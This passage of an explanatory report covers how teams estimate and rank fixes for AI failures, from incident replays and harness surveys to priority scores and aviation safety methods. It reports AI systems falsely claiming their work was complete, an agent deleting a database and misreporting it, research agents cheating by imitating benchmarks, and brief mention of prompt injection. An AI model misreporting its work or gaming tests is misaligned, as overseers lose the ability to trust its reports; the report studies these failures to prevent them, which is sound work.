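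The warning result is impressive, but the researchers knew which hazard to name because they had read the incident report. An engineer trying to prevent the next incident would have to find the hazard first. Asking users to confirm an action works only if they read the request, and a doctor who signs a note after four seconds might approve a deletion just as quickly.

Sometimes incident records are enough to set an upper limit on the preventable share, without any replay. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. A perfect defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads, could therefore have prevented at most the other 10, or 14%. A company with a similar mix of incidents has a strong reason to spend less of its budget on such defences, unless it expects attacks to become more common or more harmful.

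A rebuilt incident is only as accurate as its source. Wang and colleagues couldn't see the companies' logs, so they filled in missing details with neutral defaults. They also had to correct 76 of the 253 incident records they collected, and found two that conflicted with their sources. According to one headline, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error, so fixing the agent would not have prevented the deletion.

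A safeguard's success can also depend on what information it receives. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (2026) reports a test of four guardrails on 24 invented scenarios in which the consequences of an action depended on the state of the system. Three received only the proposed action and caught none of the dangerous cases. The fourth, a language model that also received the system's state, caught all 24 and raised no false alarms. The researchers wrote the scenarios to test this distinction, so 24 out of 24 is not an estimate of the catch rate in real incidents. The result is still a good reason to give a safeguard details of the system's state, such as which database a command would affect.

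### Judging past cases

Most public records contain too little detail for a replay, but experts can still read them and judge whether a fix would have helped. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) did this for 52 incidents from March 2016 to January 2026 in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. The fix was a layered "harness", the software that connects a model to the outside world. It would screen inputs, require permission for risky actions, filter outputs, isolate the agent in a restricted environment and monitor its behaviour. They judged that it would have fully prevented 40 incidents and partly mitigated 11. The remaining incident involved CICERO, Meta's system for playing the board game Diplomacy, whose failure they attributed mainly to its internal goals.

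At face value, the preventable share is 77%, or 98% if the 11 partial cases count in full. Both figures are probably much too high for a real harness.

Hindsight is one reason estimates of what a fix would have prevented can be too high. Once a reader knows that an agent deleted a database, she can easily name a permission check that would have stopped it. The designer had to decide in advance which actions need permission, without constantly interrupting the user. In an example harness that Ng and colleagues describe, a coding agent may run a project's tests without asking. In the reconstructed Replit incident, running the tests wiped the live data, so that harness's permission check would not have prevented the loss. The harness also blocks the agent's network access, which would have protected a database on another machine.

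The coding also assumes that each layer works. RealHarm's replay gives reason to doubt this, since the ten moderation systems missed between 24% and 90% of the failures. If the harness had worked in only 60% of the 40 "fully preventable" cases, it would have stopped 24 incidents, or 46% of all incidents. Because the survey judged the harness as a whole, an engineer can't tell from its results how many incidents any single layer would have prevented.

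Case selection also affects the estimate. The incidents came from research papers, security disclosures, vendor reports, news stories and databases, which favour failures with a clear technical explanation. Some well-known cases involved no documented harm. Ng and colleagues call EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a data breach, but *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of agent failures, codes it as a demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer. Fixing such a vulnerability may be worthwhile, but the estimate shouldn't count the fix as one that would have prevented past harm.

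The researchers also have a stake in the answer, because their paper argues that safety should depend on the harness instead of on training the model. They chose the cases, defined the remedy and judged whether it would have worked. However, they published the coding of each incident, so others can challenge it. They also fairly describe the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not causal proof for each incident. The survey gives good reason to consider a harness, but it doesn't support a reliable estimate of how many incidents one would prevent.

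Their second audit may be more useful to an engineer. It covers 32 cases in which an AI system wrongly claimed that its work was correct or complete. For each case, they named the minimum evidence that would have exposed the false claim. Looking up citations would have been enough in 8 cases, captured logs in 8 and a test run in 7. They point out that such checks stop people from accepting the false claim, but can't undo damage that the agent has already done. A log might show that an agent deleted a database and gave a false account of it, but only an earlier safeguard could have prevented the deletion.

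A team can make its own expert judgements more reliable by specifying one fix and not telling the judges how each session ended. The team should also include ordinary sessions that went well, because incidents alone can't show how much legitimate work the fix would interrupt. If the judges say that a permission check would have blocked 80% of the sessions that ended in harm and 40% of the others, the check would stop many incidents but also interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

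### Testing new rules on the same tasks

In a controlled test, engineers run the same tasks with and without a fix, changing nothing else. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) used this approach to test a system of the same name that derives new rules from incidents. After an agent acts, AIR checks the result against rules written in plain language. For example, if a rule detects that the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected folder, AIR limits the damage by having the agent delete the copy, confirm that nothing else is exposed, and end the task. To help prevent a repeat, AIR then has the agent write a second rule that blocks later plans to copy files from system folders into user folders.

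To find out how much the new rules contribute, the researchers ran a sample of risky tasks three times. The first round had no blocking rules, and AIR added or refined them as incidents occurred:

| Type of agent | Tasks | Incidents in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final number of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 100 | 54 | 6 | 0 | 9 |
| Acts in a simulated home | 100 | 67 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
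| Uses a web browser | 50 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Incidents fell by about 90% between the first two rounds. Nine rules were enough for the 54 incidents in the first row, so each rule must have covered several tasks. But the researchers tested the rules on the same tasks AIR had derived them from, so the experiment shows only that the rules can stop known incidents from recurring. Estimating the preventable share of future incidents would require testing the rules on tasks that were not used to write them.

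A rule that blocked every plan would also reduce incidents to zero. In a separate check, AIR reported no false incidents across 50 household and 35 browser tasks, all harmless. This is encouraging, though the agent completed only 8 of the browser tasks. The check counted false incident reports, which are different from harmless plans that the new rules might block. Safe tasks took about 1.4 times as long with AIR on.

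### Automated repair of ten chosen failures

Controlled tests can also measure the effects of changes to the model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, hallucination, revealing private information and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each read earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and used the resulting score to choose what to try next.

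The researchers measured how far each method moved the model towards a perfect score:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 90% closes three quarters of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks for each failure, and the researchers combined the results with a geometric mean. A method therefore scored zero overall if even one benchmark score did not improve.

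Researchers at Anthropic report that the best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the score on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost every comparison, to Petri, a tool that tests models in simulated conversations. But the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised for a single benchmark.

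The researchers checked for side effects with tests of general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They rejected a method if it made any of these scores clearly worse, so a small loss could go unnoticed. They also checked whether training made a model refuse harmless requests, but only in the runs with larger models. The main experiment lacked this check, which is a significant gap because a model that refuses too much can look safer on a benchmark of harmful requests. They also didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

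Closing 85% of the deception gap on the benchmark, as the agents did on average, doesn't mean 85% fewer incidents involving deception, because benchmark questions don't occur in the same proportions as situations in real use. Training the model also wouldn't fix contributing causes outside it, such as a doctor who signs notes without reading them.

Even so, the study suggests that some repairs are becoming much cheaper. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, while the researchers paid human experts $150 an hour. Its best methods beat the experts' best ideas after 6.4 hours on average, although the experts could not revise their ideas after seeing results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already reported that an agent could reduce sycophancy, political bias and some attempts to get around safeguards with little human help.

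Choosing which failures to fix matters more when repairs take less work. Specialists' time limits what a company can fix if each repair takes them months, but once agents can try about 150 methods in two days, the harder work is deciding what to fix and building a test that measures it. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers had studied widely and that a deployed model could plausibly show. They didn't rank them by harm in real use, and they acknowledge that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. If companies pointed agents only at existing benchmarks, models would improve mostly on problems that researchers had already noticed. The scribe's maker would still need to discover that its software invents allergies and write a test for it.

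Separate fixes can also interfere with each other. So in a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, the researchers had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one of them much worse. A company that fixes and measures only the failure currently in the news could miss such a trade-off.

### Reported responses

News reports often mention what a company did after an incident, but they seldom show whether it helped. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract responses to incidents from 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They found responses in 6,893 articles and gave them 23,994 labels of 32 types. One new category, "Avoidance and Denial", covers organisations that reject responsibility for the harm or deny that any occurred.

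Despite the paper's title, these data can't show what works. One of the paper's examples comes from a *Daily Mail* article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. The model extracted nine responses, including an apology, the removal of more than 50 channels and stricter enforcement of YouTube's rules. According to the article's headline, the app was still showing disturbing videos.

A response may be common because it is cheap or easy to announce. An article written in the week of an incident can't show whether the failure returned. The other 2,812 articles don't mention a response, but someone may still have acted. To find out which responses worked, researchers would need harm rates before and after each one, along with rates for similar systems that didn't change. The taxonomy is useful earlier, as a list of options for an engineer who has thought only of retraining the model.

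### From one incident to a family of tests

After the repair, engineers can keep the recorded failure as a regression test. McGregor, Paeth and Lam wanted the AI Incident Database to collect "variants" partly so that many inputs that had caused similar harm could become a dataset for testing new systems (*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, 2022).

One example is seldom enough. Take the invented case in which a scribe recorded "no known allergies" for a patient who had said she was allergic to penicillin. A family of tests could include these:

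| The patient says | What the test varies | The note should record |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | Nothing | A penicillin allergy |
| The same sentence, with a child crying | Background noise | A penicillin allergy |
| "Penicillin brings me out in hives" | Wording | A penicillin allergy |
| "I can't wear latex gloves, I'm allergic" | Substance | A latex allergy |
| "My mother is allergic to penicillin" | Person | No penicillin allergy for the patient |
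| "I have no allergies" | Fact | No known allergies |

The last two tests catch a fix that goes too far, such as one that records an allergy whenever anyone mentions penicillin. Engineers should also run the family of tests on the old version of the software. If the old version passes a test meant to expose the failure, the test doesn't reproduce it.

Each test needs repeated runs. The scribe lost the allergy in only 60 of 100 runs of the original recording, so a single run would have a 40% chance of passing without any repair. Rare failures need far more runs. Engineers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs 2% of the time. For rebuilt agent incidents, Wang and colleagues calculate that the true harm rate could still be about 20% after 15 runs without harm. They put the cost of rerunning their whole set on a new model at $0.54 to $47, so a vendor could afford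 to do it before every release.

The most misleading result is a false pass, in which the software passes the test but the failure mode remains. Suppose the scribe's maker responds to Rebecca Green's case by programming the scribe to delete any sentence that contains "psychedelic mushrooms". A replay of her appointment would pass, but the scribe could still write that the next patient uses LSD. It would also delete true statements from the files of patients who do take mushrooms.

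Automatically written rules can have the same fault. Xiao and colleagues found that a language model sometimes wrote rules that fitted its examples too closely. One such rule, against putting a metal fork in a microwave, could miss other dangerous objects. A rule that treated every use of the microwave as a fire hazard would instead cause false alarms.

Engineers can detect a false pass by hiding part of the test family from whoever writes the fix. If the new version passes all ten visible tests but only four of ten hidden ones, the fix probably depends on the recorded wording. The second set has to stay hidden because both people and agents can learn to pass tests without repairing the system. Chen and colleagues caught 39 cheating attempts among 1,601 methods, and in 10 of those attempts the agent had built training data that imitated a benchmark.

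## Ranking the candidate fixes

A team with several promising fixes usually can't build them all at once. A simple score combines the estimates from the earlier steps to put them in order:

priority score = (recorded count ÷ capture share) × severity × preventable share ÷ cost

Dividing the recorded count by the capture share estimates how many events happened. Multiplying that estimate by severity gives the total harm, and multiplying by the preventable share gives the harm the fix would stop. Dividing by the effort the fix takes gives the harm prevented per unit of effort, such as a week of engineering. The score uses the number of events instead of the harm rate because a fix does more good when more people encounter the failure. It assumes that next year will resemble last year, so a team whose product is growing quickly should increase the count by the growth it expects.

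Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service assistant with three known failures. It gives wrong advice about refunds, it sometimes shows one customer's data to another, and it misses signs that a customer may be at risk of self-harm. The numbers below are invented. A severity of 50 means that one instance of the failure is as bad as 50 instances of wrong refund advice.

| | Wrong refund advice | Data shown to the wrong customer | Missed self-harm signals |
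|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded count | 400 | 20 | 5 |
| Capture share | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Estimated real events | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |
| Severity | 1 | 50 | 200 |
| Total harm | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Preventable share | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm prevented | 300 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Cost in weeks | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Harm prevented per week | 30 | 400 | 100 |

Refund advice has by far the most reports, but missed self-harm signals do the most harm. The available fix for missed self-harm signals is slow to build and stops only a fifth of cases, so the team would prevent the most harm per week by working on data exposure.

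If the capture share for missed self-harm signals is 0.01 instead of 0.05, the same five reports represent 500 events. The score rises from 100 to 500, and self-harm moves to the top of the ranking.

### Which estimate decides the order

The score is a product, so an input that is wrong by a factor of four makes the score wrong by the same factor. Data exposure scores exactly four times as high as self-harm, so the team should ask which of its estimates could be wrong by that much.

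The time estimate is probably not far off, since an experienced team would rarely estimate 40 weeks for a job that takes 10. The preventable share could be wrong, but engineers can check it by testing a prototype. Chance alone could make a count of five reports misleading. If reports arrive independently, a 95% interval for the expected number runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, which gives scores from 32 to 233. The same calculation for data exposure gives 244 to 618, so chance variation in the counts probably doesn't change the order.

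The order of the fixes changes if the capture share falls below 1.25%, and the team has little reason to rule that out. Voluntary reporting in the hospitals that Classen and colleagues studied had a capture share of only about 1.1%, and a customer in distress may be even less likely than a nurse to file a report.

The easiest next step may therefore be to measure the capture share before building anything. Suppose customers gave signs of self-harm in 2,000 conversations. The assistant would have missed 100 of them (one in twenty) if the capture share is 5%, and 500 (one in four) if it is 1%. Reviewers who read 100 of these conversations, chosen at random, would expect to find about 5 misses at the 5% share and 25 at the 1% share, a difference that is easy to detect. Finding the 2,000 conversations is the difficult part, because a search that relies on the assistant's own detection would leave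 out the ones it missed.

Ranking fixes by harm prevented per week can also make poor use of a fixed budget. Suppose the capture share is 0.02, so the self-harm fix would prevent 10,000 units of harm, or 250 per week of work, and the team has 40 weeks. If the team followed the ranking, it would start with data exposure, which would leave too little time for the self-harm fix, and then spend 10 of the remaining weeks on refunds. Those two fixes would prevent 8,300 units, fewer than the self-harm fix alone. When there are only a few large projects to choose from, the team should compare whole sets of fixes that fit the budget.

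### Ratings instead of estimates

Many engineering teams don't have estimates like these and use ratings instead. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method from military and aerospace engineering, a team lists every way a part or process could fail, along with the effects and causes. The team then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the cause arises) and for detection. A detection rating of 10 means existing checks would almost certainly miss the problem. Multiplying the three ratings gives a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and the team works first on the failures with the highest numbers.

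The listing is valuable because it makes engineers think about failures that haven't happened yet, which no incident database can do. The multiplication is much weaker because the ratings are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not necessarily twice as bad. For example, on scales from 1 to 3, a failure with severity 3 and occurrence 1 has a product of 3, so it ranks below a failure rated 2 on both scales, which has a product of 4. If the team had labeled its severity levels 1, 2 and 5 instead, the products would be 5 and 4 and the ranking would flip, even though the failures and the order of the levels would be the same.

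Ten-point scales also understate large differences. A self-harm signal missed by the assistant is 200 times as severe as a wrong refund, but the largest possible ratio between two severity ratings is ten. A severe failure can therefore rank below a moderate one. For example, a failure rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection scores 80, while one rated 5 on all three scales scores 125.

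Incident data can make the ranking worse if a team bases the occurrence rating on complaints, because a failure that customers seldom notice then gets a low rating however common it is. A high detection rating may partly offset this, but only by chance, because it describes the company's own checks, not how often customers complain.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint FMEA handbook that replaced the product with "action priority" tables. A team looks up its three ratings to get a high, medium or low priority. The tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. They give the failure that scored 80 a high priority and the one that scored 125 a low priority, which is a clear improvement. But the tables still depend on the same subjective ratings, give many different failures the same priority, and leave out what a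 fix would cost or prevent.

A risk matrix, which is related to FMEA but simpler, is a grid with likelihood on one axis, severity on the other and a colour or label in each cell. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, perhaps fewer than a tenth. It can also give the higher rating to the smaller risk.

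A two-by-two grid can rank one failure above another that has more expected harm. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the grid labels a risk "high" if both are above 0.5, "medium" if one is, and "low" if neither is. A failure with a probability of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05 gets "medium", although its expected harm is only 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035. A failure with 0.4 on both scales gets "low", although its expected harm is 0.16, more than four times as much. Cox found that when frequent risks tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can do worse than choosing at random. Product failures often follow that pattern, as the refund and self-harm cases do.

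Ratings are still useful for a first pass. A team with 200 possible failures can't estimate five quantities for each, but it can usually use rough ratings to pick out 20 that deserve proper estimates. The cutoff at that stage should be low enough to keep a failure rated low for occurrence but very high for severity.

### How American aviation chose its safety projects

From July 1994 to January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, in which 841 people died. Government and industry responded by forming the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which aimed to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80% in ten years. Robert Matthews, a government safety analyst who took part, described the team's methods in AeroSafety World (2007).

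CAST began with the accident types that killed the most people, including "controlled flight into terrain", in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. The analysts for that type took ten well-documented accidents, wrote out the sequence of events in each, and identified what had gone wrong at each point. They then proposed remedies, which CAST calls interventions, and rated how effective each would be. Other specialists judged whether each one was feasible. Separating the two judgments is sensible because someone who knows a remedy is expensive may be tempted to rate it as less effective.

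The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Accident Reduction (ALAR) Joint Safety Implementation Team (JSIT)* (2001) shows the scoring in detail. The analysts had proposed 192 interventions against accidents during approach and landing, and had rated 171 of them for effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 6. The implementation team grouped all 192 into 20 projects. Small groups of specialists then rated each intervention's feasibility from 1 to 3, averaging six considerations:

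- whether the technology works;
- whether anyone can pay for it;
- whether it fits into normal operations;
- whether it can be ready on time;
- whether it needs a long regulatory process;
- whether the public will accept it.

The team multiplied effectiveness by feasibility and set a cut-off of 5.1 out of a possible 18. A project became a high priority if at least one of its interventions reached the cut-off, and 13 of the 20 did. Earlier work or other programmes already covered six of those 13. Of the other seven, the team merged one into existing projects and sent another, on monitoring the condition of aircraft equipment, back for more research. That left five: aircraft design, flight crew training, cockpit equipment, maintenance procedures and safety culture.

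Multiplying the two ratings has the same flaw as the risk priority number. An intervention rated 5 for effectiveness and 1 for feasibility would score 5.0 and miss the cut-off. One rated 1.7 for effectiveness and 3 for feasibility would score 5.1 and pass, although the team's colour code marks an effectiveness of 1.7 in red. The team seems to have understood this problem. It considered research proposals separately so that low short-term ratings would not rule out ideas with a large long-term benefit, and it used the scores to start a discussion among specialists, who made the final choice.

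As more teams finished their work, projects against different kinds of accident began to compete for the same money. CAST set up a permanent group of analysts to compare them by a method closer to the priority score. According to AeroSafety World, the analysts gave every accident in their data a severity score and estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of each accident. In outline:

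risk reduced = sum of (severity × estimated reduction) ÷ sum of severities

Suppose the data held three accidents with severities of 10, 5 and 1, and a project would have halved the risk of the first, done nothing about the second and prevented the third. It would have reduced the total risk by (5 + 0 + 1) ÷ 16, or 37.5%. CAST compared each project's risk reduction with its cost, and left some proposals out of its plan because they would have been expensive and added little safety.

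CAST estimated that its plan had reduced the risk by 73% by 2007. It put the cost at $540 million over 13 years and the savings from fewer accidents at more than $670 million a year. These figures come from CAST's own analysts and depend on their judgement of what each project prevents. But the estimated savings exceed the cost by so much that the plan would probably still look worthwhile if the true savings were several times smaller.

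An AI company could copy the formula more easily than the conditions CAST used it in. A fatal airliner crash is almost impossible to hide, so the capture share is close to 1 and the analysts didn't need to correct for it. Official investigators had already written long reports on what caused the crashes. CAST's members also sent senior officials who could commit their organisations, so a high-ranking project was likely to be carried out.

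### When the biggest pile is the right place to start

Sometimes a team can skip all of this and fix whatever has the most reports. Windows Error Reporting, Microsoft's system for collecting crash reports, is a well-known example. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes its first ten years, in which it gathered billions of reports from about a billion machines. When a program fails, software on the computer collects the data, and the system sorts the reports into "buckets", each meant to hold the crashes caused by one bug. Developers use the buckets to decide what to work on. Most reports contain little data, but developers can ask for more detail on a particular bucket.

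According to Dark Reading's *How Windows 'Crash Dumps' Aid Defenders*, Microsoft estimated that 1% of flaws cause half of all crashes. The average flaw in that 1% therefore causes about 99 times as many crashes as the average flaw outside it. A developer who picked bugs at random would spend nearly all her time on flaws that few people encounter.

If capture share, severity, preventable share and cost are the same for every failure, only the count affects the order of the priority scores. Crash reports come fairly close to this, which is why raw counts work for them. The computer detects crashes automatically, so an obscure bug is about as likely to produce a report as a famous one. Some users decline to send reports, but that lowers the counts for most bugs about equally. Most crashes do about the same harm, typically some lost time and unsaved work. Each bucket corresponds roughly to one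 repair, and a correct repair stops nearly all the crashes in it.

Report counts vary much more between bugs than the time needed to fix them, so fix time seldom matters at the top of the list, even though some bugs take a day and others take months. With billions of reports, chance variation in the large buckets is also negligible.

The customer-service assistant doesn't meet these conditions. Multiplying the other terms of its score gives 20 units of harm prevented per week for each report of exposed data or a missed self-harm signal, and 0.075 for each refund complaint. One report of exposed data therefore counts as much as about 267 refund complaints, but refund complaints outnumber exposed-data reports by only 20 to 1.

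Even for crashes, the count is reliable only if reports are grouped correctly. If the system splits a bug with 90,000 crashes into three buckets of 30,000, it will rank below a bug with 40,000. If two bugs share a bucket, a developer may fix one and not understand why the reports continue. In a presentation, Microsoft (2010) acknowledged weaknesses in its sorting rules but concluded that "bucketing mostly works". That is good enough when the largest groups are so much larger than the rest. The count can also be useful when the cause is not an ordinary bug. In the same presentation, Microsoft described how a surge of crash reports in early 2007 revealed the spread of Renos, a piece of malware, without users having to complain.

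Dark Reading also reports Microsoft's finding that developers were five times as likely to fix a bug reported by the system as one reported by a person. This supports automatic reporting more than ranking by count, because an automatic report also contains technical data that makes the bug easier to find. Ranking by count also assumes that all failures are equally severe. A crash that exposes a way into the computer could matter far more than its number of reports suggests, and an error that silently corrupts a file may never be counted.

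Counts can be used to rank some failures in AI products. When an agent's request to a database times out, or a model returns text that the next program can't read, the software can detect the error every time and group it by cause. Counts can also work within a single failure mode. If 240 of the 400 refund complaints trace back to one outdated policy page, the engineers should update that page first, because the complaints are about equally severe, customers are about equally likely to report them, and each repair takes a similar amount of work. The same complaint counts become unreliable for choosing between refund failures and data exposure.

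### Scores built on AI incident records

At least two research teams have built scoring systems on the public incident records. In *CORTEX*, Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025) rank 29 groups of AI vulnerabilities, such as prompt injection, discriminatory outcomes and leaks of personal data. They say they sorted more than 1,200 cases from the AI Incident Database into these groups by hand, but their listed group counts add up to 624.

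Each group gets a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how its incident count ranks among the others, and an impact from 1 to 5, based on judgements about the kind of harm, who is exposed and which laws apply. CORTEX multiplies the two and puts the result through a curve:

U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

Here L × I is the product rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and k is 3 in the published example. U makes up 35% of the final score. Five other ratings make up the remaining 65% and cover factors such as the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation and existing safeguards.

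In the main example, a general-purpose chatbot, those five ratings are the same for all 29 vulnerabilities. They add 0.4375 to every score, which doesn't change the order. Neither does the curve, because it always rises. The method therefore ranks the vulnerabilities by likelihood times impact, with all the faults of multiplied ratings. The scores also fall between 0.438 and 0.770 whatever the likelihood and impact, so no vulnerability of this chatbot could reach the "critical" tier, which starts at 0.85.

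The likelihood rating is the weakest part. It treats the number of news stories in a database as a measure of how often something happens, without correcting for the share of incidents the database captures or for exposure. A small difference in the count can change the rating while a much larger one has no effect. Deepfakes, with 25 incidents, are rated 4 and cultural bias, with 24, is rated 3, but prompt injection, with 42, and toxic or misleading output, with 66, are both rated 5. Interfaces that make people trust a system too much have only two recorded incidents and a likelihood of 0, so multiplying likelihood by severity gives zero however severe the harm. News reports seldom describe the interface, which could easily explain the low count.

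Muhammad and colleagues test the scores by simulation. They vary likelihood and impact by up to 10% up or down, and the other ratings by similarly small amounts, then recalculate. The scores barely change, so they are stable under small errors in the ratings, but the ranking could still be wrong. In the invented scribe example earlier, two failures of the same product had capture shares that differed by a factor of 72, and a test of 10% changes would not reveal an error of that size. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that the databases suffer from under-reporting and from geographic and sectoral bias, and that the impact scores still depend heavily on expert judgement.

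In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) rank categories of harm instead of vulnerabilities. They used 816 expert annotations of cases from AIAAIC, each recording the kind of harm and the group of people it affected. To avoid inventing numerical severities, they put nine groups in order, from artists and content creators (1) through workers (5), users (6) and vulnerable groups (7) to government (8) and the general public (9). They call this order illustrative and say that anyone applying the method can substitute their own.

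They define the score as the area under a curve, but it simplifies to:

score = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) ÷ number of groups

Political and economic harm scores highest at 0.85, which corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2. Physical harm scores 0.73 and financial harm 0.51. The paper concludes that political and physical harms need the most urgent attention.

That conclusion doesn't follow from the score, which measures who was affected, not how badly or how many times. A death and a bruise count the same if both happened to workers. A category whose only annotation named the general public would score 0.94, higher than any in the study. Averaging the ranks also treats the steps between groups as equal, the numerical assumption the method was meant to avoid.

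Vei and colleagues calculate that the scores for political and economic harm and for physical harm could each be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86, depending on the order of the groups. They still describe the rankings as robust, because swapping up to five pairs of neighbouring groups changed them very little. But five such swaps can't move the general public from the top of a list of nine to the bottom, and people may disagree about severity by more than five swaps would capture. The rankings also held up reasonably well when the researchers randomly deleted up to 80% of the annotations, but this test can't reveal a bias in which cases reached the records, since the remaining annotations would have the same bias.

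The main check on the score compares it with the Criticality Index, an established measure from cybersecurity. The two agree closely, but each is a linear function of the other, so they would agree even if the score were a poor measure.

Neither set of tests shows that following the ranking would prevent more harm. A useful trial would be to calculate the scores from incidents up to a certain date, then check whether the top-ranked problems caused the most harm afterwards, measured from a different source such as audited logs or insurance claims. The trial should also include a plain incident count, because a complicated score is worth using only if it predicts harm better than a simple one. Until someone does this, the 29 CORTEX groups are useful as a checklist of vulnerabilities and the AIAAIC annotations as a record of who gets hurt, but neither score is a sound basis for a developer's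 budget.

### Severity weights

Some inputs to the score are judgments that better data could not settle. Setting the severity of a missed self-harm signal at 200 means treating one missed signal as equal to 200 wrong refunds or four data exposures. At a severity of 800, missed self-harm signals would tie with data exposure for first place.

A team can at least show how it arrived at such a number. Most missed signals lead to no injury and a few may lead to a death, so severity is an average over the outcomes, weighted by probability. If one missed signal in 1,000 contributes to a death, and the team counts a death as equal to 200,000 wrong refunds, deaths alone give a severity of 200. If it counts a death as equal to a million, severity is 1,000 and the score rises to 500. Research could improve the estimate of one in 1,000, but the value of a death relative to a refund is a moral judgement,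 and the people who make it should recognise it as one.

People also disagree about the severity of individual cases. Vei and colleagues note that editors of the AI Incident Database often give the same incident different severity ratings, partly because the reports are incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI companies have no standard system for triage, the sorting of new incidents by urgency, so ratings from two companies may not be comparable. To deal with these disagreements, a team can have several people set the weights separately and calculate a ranking from each set. If data exposure comes first in every ranking, the team can start fixing it without agreeing on the weights.

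A ranking can overlook a serious problem because of the unit of harm it uses. Air turbulence killed four people in 50 years, according to AeroSafety World, so a ranking by deaths would put it near the bottom. But it also caused the largest share of serious injuries, especially among flight attendants, and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) gave it a dedicated team.

### Who bears the harm

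The ranking also depends on whose harm the score includes. A manager might measure severity by what each failure costs the company. A missed self-harm signal usually costs it nothing, unless the family sues. If this measure lowered the signal's average severity from 200 wrong refunds to 5, its score would fall to 2.5, well below refund advice, and the team would leave the customers in the most danger until last. A safety ranking should count the harm to customers and bystanders, and the company can record its own losses in a separate column.

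A sum of harm also doesn't reflect how the harm is distributed. Suppose the shop had 20,000 conversations about refunds, 1,000 of them in Polish. The assistant gave wrong advice in 600 of the Polish conversations and 400 of the others, so the error rate was 60% in Polish and about 2% in other languages. One ten-week fix would prevent 300 errors in the other languages, and another would prevent 250 in Polish. The first scores higher, at 30 errors prevented per week of work compared with 25. A team that weights errors in Polish more than 1.2 times as heavily as other errors, because Polish speakers are worse served, would choose the Polish fix. It would have a good case, since the assistant is close to useless for those customers.

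### Minimum protections

Some companies will want to guarantee a minimum level of protection regardless of the ranking. The law may require it, as it often does for personal data. A company may also decide that no number of refunds should outweigh a customer's life. A minimum also protects against bad estimates. If the capture share could be 5% or 1%, a rule that doesn't depend on it is safer than a score that does. This matters most for failures that could cause a catastrophe before anyone has recorded a case.

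The team first schedules the fixes it needs to meet its minimum standards, then ranks the rest by score. Suppose it has 40 weeks and must improve its response to self-harm signals. By the original estimates, the self-harm fix would take all 40 weeks and prevent 4,000 units of harm, while fixing data exposure and refunds instead would have prevented 8,300. Meeting the standard therefore means preventing 4,300 fewer units of harm. The team may still think this worthwhile, but it should know the size of the difference and set few such standards. If every failure has one, meeting them will take all the available time and the team will no longer have a ranking.

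A guarantee also has to specify a result, not just the work to be done. Suppose the company promises to miss no more than 20 (1%) of the 2,000 conversations with signs of self-harm. The available fix would prevent only a fifth of the estimated 100 misses, leaving 80. To keep its promise, the company would also need another measure, such as passing any conversation with a hint of distress to trained staff while engineers look for a better fix.

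## Checking whether a fix worked

After releasing a fix, most teams check whether incidents have gone down. Suppose the scribe's maker recorded ten incidents of a false allergy entry harming a patient in the six months before a fix and five in the six months after, with the same number of consultations in each period. These counts are too small to show that the fix halved the harm.

### Small counts

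If the fix did nothing, each of the 15 incidents was as likely to happen before it as after it, like heads or tails in 15 coin tosses. Of the 32,768 possible sequences of tosses, 4,944 have five or fewer heads, and the same number have five or fewer tails. A fix with no effect would therefore produce a split at least as uneven as 10 to 5, in either direction, 30% of the time. This is an exact two-sided p-value of 0.30, and researchers conventionally want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

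The fix may still have worked. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 87% to a rise of 61%, so the data can't distinguish an excellent repair from a harmful one. The same halving becomes convincing only with more incidents:

| Before | After | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 15 | 0.04 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.01 |

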